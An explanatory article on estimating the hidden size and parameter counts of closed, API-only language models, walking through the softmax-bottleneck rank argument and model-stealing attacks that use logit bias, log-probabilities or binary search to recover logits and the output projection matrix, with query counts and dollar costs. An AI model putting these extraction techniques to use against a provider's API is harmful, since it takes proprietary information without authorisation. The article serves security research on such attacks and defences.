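# Inferring the hidden size and parameter count of API-only language models

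## What does an API reveal about a closed language model, and what does "size" mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can count them. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a prompt over the internet and returns the model's continuation. They rarely disclose the number of parameters, so outsiders have looked for ways to estimate it from the returned text, sometimes the probabilities the model computed in producing that text, the response time and the price.

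### Why developers withhold the number, and who wants it

OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, 175 billion, in 2020. Three years later, its GPT-4 report gave no details of the architecture, including model size, and Google's PaLM 2 report withheld the same information. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) interprets the first as a matter of training cost and the second as a concern that a model is easier to attack when more about it is public. OpenAI's 2026 model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, still gives no parameter count, though it lists the model's price, rate limits, knowledge cutoff and maximum input length (922,000 tokens).

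Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, suspects a plainer commercial motive. Parameter count largely determines how much computing power and memory a provider needs to serve a model, so a customer who knew the count could check what the service costs to run. Such a customer could also guess at the profit margin, though Nikolić does not make this point.

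Model size also helps customers choose between models. If two models score alike on a benchmark, the smaller one is usually the better buy, because it does the same work with less computation. Researchers want to know size as a control variable, because without it they cannot tell whether a closed model beats an open one through better algorithms, better data or greater scale. Competitors want to know the same thing for commercial reasons. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds auditors, as well as security researchers and forensic experts who need to work out what is running behind an unknown API. Size also matters to regulators, since some laws impose duties based on the amount of computation used in training, which depends partly on size.

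### One token, from prompt to probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Moonshot publishes the model's dimensions in the model card *Kimi K3*.

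The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. In Kimi K3, each vector has 7,168 entries. This length is the hidden dimension, which is also called the embedding size or width. The vectors then pass through Kimi K3's 93 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. The layers change the numbers in each vector but not its length.

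The model chooses the next token using only the vector that leaves the last layer at the last position. The model multiplies this final hidden vector by the output projection matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the vector. In Kimi K3, this matrix is roughly 160,000 × 7,168, so it has a little over 1.1 billion weights, about 0.04% of the whole model. The multiplication produces roughly 160,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each possible next token.

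A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, then

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)],

where *n* is the size of the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model (or strictly, the software that runs it) then draws one token according to these odds, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

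APIs that disclose any information about token probabilities usually give their logarithms. In the toy example, the log-probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them are the same as those between the logits, because softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit before the final exponential. Someone who can see the log-probabilities therefore knows the logits up to one unknown constant per prompt.

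### The different sizes

The size of a model can mean its hidden dimension, its number of layers (the depth), or its number of parameters. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so it has a single parameter count. Many of the largest models are not dense and have two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token.

The alternative, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, replaces each layer's single feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a gating function sends each token to only a few of them (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). Its total parameters are all the weights it stores, and its active parameters are the weights used to process one token. This design appeals to developers because they can increase stored capacity without a matching rise in the work per token, though the system is harder to run.

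Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active for any given token. It selects 16 of 896 experts per token, which is under 2%. The active share of parameters is higher because some weights, such as those for attention and two shared experts, are used for every token. The provider still has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters available, since the next token may use any of the experts.

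The gap between total and active parameters used to be narrower. Mixtral 8x7B, an open MoE model whose technical report came out in 2024, has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones, a ratio of less than four to one. For Kimi K3 the ratio is 27 to one. Saying that a closed model "has a trillion parameters" is therefore less informative than it used to be, and anyone who repeats such a figure should say whether it is the total or the active count.

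One measure of a model's size does not determine the others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 61 layers, 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Its hidden dimension is 7,168, the same as Kimi K3's. An outsider who recovered this dimension exactly would still not know which of the two models was behind the API, even though they differ by a factor of nearly two in total parameters and slightly more than two in active ones.

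### Reading and writing

A model answers a request in two stages, which load the hardware differently. During prefill it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the hardware can process them in parallel. During decode it produces the answer token by token, and each new token needs another pass through the layers because it depends on the one before. (The server stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that it need not compute them again.)

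An API customer can time both prefill and decode. When the prompt is long, the time to first token mostly reflects prefill, and the pace of the tokens after that reflects decode. The two are harder to separate in reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before the answer. If the API hides that working, the wait for the first visible token includes a lot of decode time.

### Kinds of access

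The most revealing API would return every logit for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues start from this case to explain their method, but they knew of no production model that offered it. Researchers have this access when they run an open-weight model on their own machines, so they test most of the field's techniques on open models.

The next level of access down is an API that returns a few log-probabilities and also accepts a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logit of a chosen token. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* documents both settings, with log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position and biases between −100 and 100. Both have ordinary uses. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token, and Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented log-probabilities to Google's customers as a way to see the alternatives to Gemini's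 chosen tokens and so build more reliable applications. For estimating size, the two settings are much more useful together than either is alone, because a large enough bias can lift any token in a vocabulary of 160,000 into the 20 that the API returns.

Many APIs offered this combination for their best models until Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 what it revealed about the models. It is harder to find now. xAI's *Inference API* reference page lists logit bias as unsupported, and OpenAI warns that support for settings varies by model.

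An API can reveal even less by returning only one log-probability for each token it generates, with no alternatives and no logit bias. Ellis and colleagues designed their method for this situation. Real examples are less clear-cut. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that several OpenAI models of the GPT-5.4 generation returned a log-probability for the sampled token but an empty list of alternatives, and that requesting two or more alternatives produced a server error. A later post reported that 20 alternatives worked on GPT-5.4 itself but still not on the mini version, so the restriction looks more like a fault than a policy.

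The last kind of access is text only, and by late 2026 it was what customers got from leading models at three of the largest developers:

- **OpenAI.** The guide OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". The cheaper GPT-6 Luna does.
- **Anthropic.** For customers whose code targets OpenAI's API, Anthropic runs a compatibility layer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores logit bias and always returns an empty log-probability field.
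- **Google.** A developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The reply on Google's forum was that this was working as intended for all 3.X models. Google had introduced the feature with some fanfare in July 2025.

Ellis and colleagues call one log-probability per token the minimum consistent with modern APIs. For these models that is already too optimistic.

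Elsewhere, log-probabilities remain fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-character prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when requested, between 5 and 20 per token depending on the provider. OpenRouter also carries open-weight models, whose sizes are public, so the share among closed models may well differ.

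Customers can see response time and price with all of these kinds of access, because a provider cannot easily hide how long an answer takes and has to tell customers what they will pay. Neither depends on the model alone, though. OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but batch processing is half that price and the fast mode is double. The price of the same model therefore varies fourfold, and its speed also varies with the mode.

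The table pairs each kind of evidence with the size it bears on most directly.

| Evidence | Least access that supplies it | Size it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of many tokens across many prompts | One log-probability per generated token, though logit bias makes the work far cheaper | Hidden dimension |
| Time to first token on long prompts | Text only | Number of layers, given an estimate of the hidden dimension |
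| Speed of decode | Text only | Active parameters |
| Price per token | The published price list | Active parameters, loosely |
| Recall of facts and of famous texts | Text only | Total parameters |

Most of these links are statistical. Someone measures open models of known size, fits a curve, and uses the curve to estimate the closed model's size. The exception is the hidden dimension, which an outsider with enough access can sometimes recover exactly, because a model such as Kimi K3 computes all 160,000 of its logits from only 7,168 numbers.

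## Why do a model's outputs reveal its hidden dimension?

Suppose an API returned every logit for every prompt. Real APIs return less, but outsiders can sometimes rebuild the missing logits from partial outputs. Kimi K3's 160,000 logits vary in at most 7,168 independent ways from prompt to prompt, and anyone who collected the logits for enough prompts could count those ways.

### One multiplication

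Let *h* be the hidden dimension, *n* the number of tokens in the vocabulary, **g** the final hidden vector and **W** the output projection matrix, with its *n* rows and *h* columns. The logits **z** are

**z** = **Wg**.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns in the proportions that the vector gives:

**z** = *g*₁**w**₁ + *g*₂**w**₂ + … + *g*ₕ**w**ₕ,

where **w**₁ is the first column of **W**, and so on. Training fixes the columns. A new prompt changes only the *h* proportions. Every logit vector the model can produce is therefore a mixture of the same *h* columns, and mixtures of *h* columns have at most *h* independent directions. The rest of the network makes no difference to this, however many layers or experts it has, because it affects the logits only through **g**.

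In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck. They studied how it affects the quality of a model's predictions, not what it reveals about the model's size. Models of the time had hidden dimensions in the hundreds, and they suspected that representing the true next-word probabilities of a natural language takes far more dimensions, perhaps as many as 100,000. They removed the limit by averaging several softmax distributions.

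Most developers kept the ordinary output layer anyway. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), even very different architectures end in a single linear map followed by softmax. The limit is also milder than it looks. Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden dimension of 2 is enough, in principle, to bring the probability of the most likely next token as close as one likes to its correct value. But they also find that during training the output layer discards 95–99% of the gradient (the signal used to adjust the weights), measured by its norm. Developers may therefore one day redesign this layer for reasons unrelated to hiding the model's size. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes one such redesign, which adds a second route to the prediction. The method below assumes the ordinary layer, since a model with this second route need not obey the bound.

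### The rank lemma

Carlini and colleagues turn the bound into a measurement. Send *m* different prompts, with *m* larger than *h*, and write the logit vectors side by side as the columns of a table **Q**. Write the corresponding hidden vectors, which the outsider cannot see, as the columns of a table **H**. Then **Q** = **WH**. The rank of a table is the number of its columns that are independent, meaning that no mixture of the others reproduces them. The lemma has two parts:

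- The rank of **Q** is never more than *h*.
- If **W** and **H** both have rank *h*, the rank of **Q** is exactly *h*.

A product of two matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, so the product of **W** and **H** has rank at most *h*. If the *h* columns of **W** are independent, **W** sends different hidden vectors to different logit vectors, so the product has the same rank as **H**.

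The assumption about **W** would fail only if one of its columns were a linear combination of the others, which is unlikely to happen by chance when each column has 160,000 entries. The assumption about **H** would fail if the prompts never moved the hidden vector in some direction, which is why Carlini and colleagues use random prompts. They consider both failures very unlikely. A failure would make the model look narrower than it is, never wider, because the first part of the lemma holds regardless.

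A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2 illustrates the lemma. The outsider sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of **W** | Logit, prompt 1: **g** = (1, 2) | Logit, prompt 2: **g** = (3, 1) | Logit, prompt 3: **g** = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

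The third prompt's logits are a weighted sum of the first two prompts' logits. Call the weights *a* and *b*. Token A requires *a* + 3*b* = 5 and token B requires 2*a* + *b* = 5, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. Two unknowns can satisfy two equations, so the match on A and B is not evidence of a pattern. But the same weights also give the correct logits for C (2 × 3 + 4 = 10) and D (2 × 0 + 5 = 5). The third prompt therefore adds nothing new, and neither would a fourth. The rank is 2, which is the hidden dimension. If the hidden dimension had been 3, these weights would almost certainly have given the wrong logits for C and D.

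The outsider needs more than *h* prompts to see this. The rank is 1 after one prompt and 2 after two, and it indicates the hidden dimension only once a further prompt fails to raise it.

### Counting directions when the numbers are rounded

Real models compute with rounded numbers, often 16-bit, which makes an exact rank test unreliable. If the last 5 in the table came back as 5.01, no mixture of the first two columns would match the third, and the strict rank would be 3 instead of 2.

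The standard tool for this problem is the singular value decomposition. It splits a table into perpendicular directions and gives each one a size, called its singular value, in decreasing order. The number of singular values above zero equals the rank. The toy table's singular values are about 15.13, 3.34 and 0. With the rounding error, the third becomes about 0.0017 and the first two barely change.

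The third value is easy to recognise as an artefact by eye, but automating the check requires a rule. Carlini and colleagues divide each singular value by the next one, cut where the ratio is largest, and call the number of values before the cut the numerical rank. In the toy example the ratios are about 4.5 and nearly 2,000, so the cut correctly falls after the second value. Subtracting instead would give gaps of about 11.8 and 3.3, which would wrongly place the cut after the first. Real directions can differ enormously in size, but rounding error is smaller than any of them by a large factor.

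The rule works only with clean data. Ellis and colleagues had noisier measurements, found no sharp drop to use as a cutoff, and had to design a different detector.

The outsider does not know *h*, so the number of prompts is a guess at first. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published the same idea in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues. They suggest adding outputs until the rank stops rising, and they find that about 1,000 more outputs than *h* is enough. They also point out that a corrupted output, whether from a bug in the outsider's code or in the provider's, can make the model look wider, which is the opposite of the error a failed assumption causes. This happens because the corrupted output does not lie in the model's *h*-dimensional space and so can add a direction.

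### Log-probabilities instead of logits

APIs that disclose anything numerical return log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. For the three toy prompts the constants are about 3.44, 5.42 and 10.02, so the log-probabilities of tokens A to D are:

- prompt 1: −2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44
- prompt 2: −2.42, −4.42, −1.42, −0.42
- prompt 3: −5.02, −5.02, −0.02, −5.02

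Twice the first list plus the second no longer equals the third. It gives −7.30, −7.30, −2.30 and −7.30, which differs from the third list by 2.28 at every token. The three lists are now linearly independent, so the rank has risen to 3. It can't rise further, because Yang and colleagues proved that shifting each prompt's scores by a constant changes the rank by at most one.

An error of one in 7,168 would hardly matter, but it is easy to remove. Since the constant is the same for all tokens of a prompt, subtracting each list's own average gets rid of it. Statisticians know this as the centred log-ratio transform:

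clr(*p*)ᵢ = log *p*ᵢ − (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Centring the log-probabilities gives the same numbers as centring the logits. In the toy model, the results are (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), (−0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.75) and (−1.25, −1.25, 3.75, −1.25), and twice the first plus the second again equals the third. Finlayson and colleagues make the general point that softmax is a linear map under a suitable definition of addition for probability distributions, so it cannot add dimensions.

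### Why a few thousand tokens are enough

So far the outsider has collected scores for the whole vocabulary, which is wasteful. Dropping a token removes one row from **W**. The remaining matrix still has *h* columns, and as long as it keeps at least *h* independent rows its rank does not change. In the toy model, tokens A, B and C alone would have given the same answer. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any subset of more than *h* tokens will do, barring bad luck in the choice. (With log-probabilities, the outsider centres over the chosen tokens only.)

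For a model shaped like Kimi K3, using 7,500 prompts and the full vocabulary would require collecting 1.2 billion scores. Using only 7,500 tokens from the vocabulary would require 56 million, about a twentieth as many.

Some choices of tokens do work badly in practice. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the same fact to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the model's outputs. They removed the unknown constant by subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others, so in theory *h* + 1 log-probabilities hold everything in the final hidden vector. In practice, their system did better with *h* + 100 tokens drawn at random than with the first *h* in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of those first tokens have nearly dependent rows in **W**. Using a hundred or so extra tokens, all drawn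 at random, reduces this risk with little added work.

### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues tried the method on six open models, where anyone can look up the right answer.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
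| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six estimates are within one of the true hidden dimension. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, Pythia-1.4B's singular values showed no drop, and prompts beyond that number added no significant singular values. Finlayson and colleagues found that the drop came exactly at the true hidden dimension in several smaller Pythia models, with dimensions from 512 to 1,024. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same dimension from LLaMA-7B, with the same number of queries, after reducing the precision of its weights to 8 bits and then to 4.

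An outsider would probably correct an answer like 2,047 to 2,048 by hand, since developers favor numbers that are round in binary. Ellis and colleagues automate this correction by rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple of 128. This would fix the estimates for Pythia-1.4B and even GPT-2 Small. But it would make the estimate for GPT-2 XL worse, changing it from 1,599 to 1,536, because the model's true hidden size of 1,600 is not a multiple of 128.

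The error of 11 for GPT-2 Small is too large for the cut-off rule to explain. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 prompts and looked directly at its final hidden vectors, which an outsider could not do. At the model's default precision, these vectors vary in only 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic they vary in all 768, but the last dozen or so directions are far weaker than the rest. GPT-2 Small makes almost no use of 11 of its 768 dimensions, so the assumption about **H** fails for practical purposes. The method still measured the model correctly. Strictly speaking, it recovers the number of dimensions a model uses, which can be smaller than the length of its hidden vectors. In the other five models, the two numbers agree to within one.

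The count is precise enough to reveal how a model normalises its hidden vector just before the output layer. Nearly all models use one of two common methods. RMSNorm only rescales the vector. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a fixed vector, called a bias, which restores it. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the bias by subtracting the average logit vector over all prompts. The count then fell by one for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but did not change for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. They also tested Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with biases, and found that biases alone did not cause the fall.

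### Recovering the output projection matrix

The singular value decomposition writes the table of logits as a product of three matrices, **Q** = **UΣV**ᵀ. The singular values sit in **Σ**, and **U** and **V** hold the directions. Keep only the *h* large singular values. Because **Q** also equals **WH**, multiplying both expressions by **V** gives

**UΣ** = **WHV** = **WG**, where **G** = **HV**.

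The outsider can compute the left-hand side, which is an *n* × *h* matrix, like **W**, and equals **W** multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix **G**. Carlini and colleagues checked this on the same six models by finding the **G** that fitted best and comparing the result with the true weights. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006. The error for a random matrix is about 0.02, some 30 to 700 times larger.

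The toy model shows what not knowing **G** means. If the rows of **W** for tokens A to D were instead (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the rest of the network produced (−1, 2) instead of (1, 2) for the first prompt, the logits would still be 1, 2, 3 and 0. Nobody who sees only logits could tell the two models apart. Some facts hold in both versions, such as C's row being the sum of A's and B's, but the coordinates, the lengths of the rows and the angles between them change.

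For a model of Kimi K3's dimensions, **G** would have about 51 million unknown entries, compared with 1.1 billion entries in **W**. The outsider therefore knows most of the information in this layer, but none of its individual weights.

More queries can narrow the ambiguity but not remove it. After normalisation, the hidden vectors lie on a sphere (ignoring a small correction term and the bias). A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and someone who works out its exact shape can undo the stretching. Only a rotation, possibly with a reflection, remains unknown. Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can do better from outputs alone in the usual transformer designs, because the other layers can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation without changing any output.

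Fitting the ellipsoid takes roughly *h*²/2 complete outputs, or 8.4 million for a hidden dimension of 4,096. The computing time grows with the sixth power of *h*, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64. Carlini and colleagues fitted one for a model of 14 million parameters. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta fitted one for a model with a hidden dimension of 64, and roughly extrapolated that a typical model of 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They propose that a provider could prove an output came from its model by showing that it lies on the model's ellipsoid, which a forger could not feasibly reconstruct.

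Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, so perhaps only one candidate for **W** consists entirely of permitted values, which would identify it. Carlini and colleagues raise this possibility, but finding that candidate is NP-hard in general, meaning that no one knows an efficient method that always works.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

A model's last layer maps a hidden vector to a much longer vector of logits, with one entry per vocabulary token. Because this map is linear, the logits vary in at most as many dimensions as the hidden vector has. An outsider can detect this limit because only softmax follows the last layer, and taking logarithms of the output probabilities recovers the logits up to an additive constant.

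Neither property holds in earlier layers. A typical transformer layer adds a vector of length *h* to its input, which also has length *h*, so there is no expansion that would reveal the width. The layer also contains nonlinear operations, such as normalisation, attention and the feed-forward block's activation functions. With these, a mixture of two inputs no longer produces the same mixture of the two outputs, so the algebra above doesn't apply. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to overcome this.

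Researchers had extracted whole networks before, but only small ones that used a simple activation function called ReLU. The attacks also depended on changing the input by tiny amounts and measuring how the output changed. A language model's customers can't make such small changes because the model accepts only whole tokens.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) goes further, with an attack that recovers working equivalents of all the weights in one transformer layer, including attention. The attacker knows the architecture, can feed the layer any vectors within a size limit, and can read its output for the last token. An API customer, by contrast, can send only tokens and gets back, at best, scores computed after the input has passed through every layer of the model.

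## How was the hidden dimension of deployed models recovered?

Measuring a hidden dimension of a few thousand requires the scores of a few thousand tokens for each of a few thousand prompts. Commercial APIs returned far fewer scores. In early 2024, OpenAI's API showed log-probabilities for only the top five tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. But users could set a logit bias on up to 300 tokens per request, which let them choose which tokens reached the top five.

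Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, published the basic idea of using logit bias to rebuild the probabilities that an API hides. They used these probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company places before its customers' text, rather than to measure the model. Finlayson and colleagues present their procedure as a variant of this one, while Carlini and colleagues describe the two lines of work as concurrent.

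### Reading any token through the top five

Suppose an outsider wants the logit of an unlikely token *i*. Adding a large bias *B* to that logit lifts *i* into the top five, so the API reports its log-probability. Subtracting *B* from the reported value does not give the original log-probability, because the bias also increases the sum that softmax divides by.

Carlini and colleagues get round this with a reference token *r*, the token that the model ranks first when there is no bias. The outsider biases only four other tokens, which leaves the fifth visible place for *r*. The unknown sum shifts all five log-probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels when the outsider subtracts one from another. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities that the API returns and *z* for the original logits, then

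*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵣ = *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − *B*.

(The formula in the paper has the sign of *B* the wrong way round.)

The table shows an example query with a bias of 20 on tokens A to D. No other token has a significant probability. The outsider sees only the fourth column.

| Token | Original logit | Logit after bias | Log-probability returned | *y*ᵢ − *y*ᵣ − 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 12 | 12 | −11.18 | (reference) |
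| A | 3 | 23 | −0.18 | −9 |
| B | 1 | 21 | −2.18 | −11 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −3.18 | −12 |
| D | −2 | 18 | −5.18 | −14 |

The last column is each token's original logit minus the reference's logit of 12. Subtracting 20 directly from A's −0.18 would give −20.18, but A's log-probability without the bias is about −9.

The next query biases four more tokens, and the outsider repeats this for as much of the vocabulary as they want. The recovered logits are all relative to *r*, which leaves one unknown constant per prompt that centring removes.

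The reference-token method uses one of the five visible places for the same token every time, which seems wasteful. Carlini's group and Finlayson's both found a formula that recovers the logits of all five tokens from a query without a reference, but both found that it works badly. The formula depends on how much probability is left for the tokens outside the top five. After a large bias, almost none is left, and the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In theory the formula needs 0.2 queries per logit, but in Carlini and colleagues' tests it needed 0.64 and was much less precise than the reference-token method.

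A better way to save money is to make each query produce a longer answer. The outsider gives some token *x* a large bias and four others a smaller one, chosen so that the model always picks *x* but the other four still appear in the top five. The model writes *x* over and over, and the API reports five log-probabilities at every step. Each step counts as a new prompt, because the model is continuing the original text plus one more *x*. An answer of *m* tokens therefore yields 4*m* logits.

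Customers pay by the token, and GPT-3.5 Turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to every query. A query with a one-token prompt and a one-token answer therefore cost nine tokens and revealed four logits. A 50-token answer would reveal 200 logits with the same overhead, lowering the cost from 2.25 tokens per logit to 0.29.

### One log-probability, or none

Carlini and colleagues also worked out what an outsider could do if providers tightened their APIs. In one of these settings the API shows only the top token's log-probability, and the only biases it allows are 0 and −1. A bias of −1 cannot lift anything into view. It does make the chosen token *t* less likely, though, and the top token becomes slightly more likely as a result. If the top token's log-probability is *y* without the bias and *y*′ with it, then

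probability of *t* = [exp(*y* − *y*′) − 1] / (1/*e* − 1).

Take the three-token vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0. The top token's log-probability is −0.408, and a bias of −1 on the middle token raises it to −0.240. The formula gives 0.245 for the middle token, which is correct. (The paper's main text calls the result a log-probability, but the derivation in its appendix shows that it is a probability.)

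This method needs one query per token, plus one without any bias. It is imprecise for very unlikely tokens, which make up most of a 100,000-token vocabulary after any given prompt. For example, biasing a token with a probability of one in a million changes the top token's log-probability by less than a millionth.

If the API returns no log-probabilities, the outsider can still find each logit by trial and error. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest logit, so it chooses a different token once that token's bias exceeds the gap between its logit and the highest one. In the same toy vocabulary, the middle token's gap is 1. The model chooses that token at biases of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, 3.13 and 1.56, but not at 0.78. After these seven queries the outsider knows that the gap lies between 0.78 and 1.56, and after ten that it lies between 0.98 and 1.07. Morris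 and colleagues had published this binary search. They tested it on a copy of Llama 2 that they ran themselves behind a simulated API, and found that it worked better than sampling many answers and counting them. Very unlikely words almost never appear in a sample, and their probabilities turned out to carry useful information.

Searching for one token at a time is slow because each reply gives only a yes-or-no answer. Carlini and colleagues sped it up by biasing hundreds of tokens at once. Each reply then reveals the winning token, whose biased logit is at least as high as any other token's. A program keeps an upper and a lower limit for every logit and tightens them after each reply. At first they set each bias at the midpoint of the token's remaining range, but some tokens won far more often than others. Choosing biases that gave all the tokens a roughly equal chance of winning made the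 search more precise and required fewer queries.

The next table compares the variants. Precision is the average number of binary digits on which the recovered logits agreed with the true ones.

| What the API returns | Method | Precision (bits) | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five log-probabilities | All five tokens at once | 11.5 | 0.64 |
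| Top log-probability | Bias of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens, midpoint biases | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Hiding every log-probability while leaving the bias unrestricted protects the logits less well than one might expect. The balanced search needs about 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method, but it is far more precise than reading a single log-probability with a restricted bias. It can't be improved much, because a reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, any method therefore needs at least about three queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision.

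These figures cover only the recovery of logits, which is the first half of the procedure. Carlini and colleagues did not use the weaker variants to measure any production model because of the cost. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, completed the whole procedure without log-probabilities, but on a tiny open model that they served themselves, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. Using chosen tokens alone, and without being given the hidden dimension, their program found the correct value in three independent sets of prompts. It needed 72 prompts each time. With 64 or fewer, it returned either 1 or no answer.

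The work took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, or roughly 27 per logit, which is what binary search should need to narrow an interval from a width of 100 to less than one millionth.

Chen and Gong also recovered the constant that softmax cancels out, which would be impossible in exact arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875. The same biases can bring the first token to 32 in one case and 31.875 in the other, while putting the second token ahead by about a millionth. The stored numbers are too coarse at 32 to register this lead, so the tokens tie, but at 31.875 they are fine enough and the second token wins. The chosen token therefore reveals which logits the model produced. The constant isn't needed to measure the hidden dimension,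 but it fills in a part of the output projection matrix that log-probabilities leave undetermined.

### The number of queries for a hidden dimension of 4,096

For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the outsider needs slightly more than 4,096 prompts, say 4,200. Reading the whole vocabulary with the reference-token method takes 100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 queries per prompt, or 105 million in all. But reading only 4,200 tokens is enough, and that takes 1,050 queries per prompt, or 4.4 million in all.

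| Method | All 100,000 tokens | 4,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference token, top five visible | 105 million | 4.4 million |
| Bias of 0 or −1, top one visible | 420 million | 17.6 million |
| Balanced search, no log-probabilities | 1.55 billion | 65 million |

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that 4,096 complete outputs from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $512 with the reference-token method, or about $5 per million queries. At that rate, the 4.4 million queries would cost about $22 and the 65 million about $330, provided that no query needs repeating. Longer answers would reduce the number of queries further.

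Complete outputs are worth the extra money to someone who wants more than the hidden dimension. Once the outsider has 4,096 independent outputs, 4,096 values of any new output determine the other 96,000 or so. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each further output then takes about 800 queries, compared with 20,000 or more without this shortcut. One person could collect the initial set and share it with everyone else.

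### The 2024 measurements on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues used the reference-token method with long forced answers to measure five OpenAI models available on 1 January 2024. Two of these, ada and babbage, were small models of the GPT-3 generation.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of the full output projection matrix | Matrix extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | Yes |
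| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | Yes |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | No |

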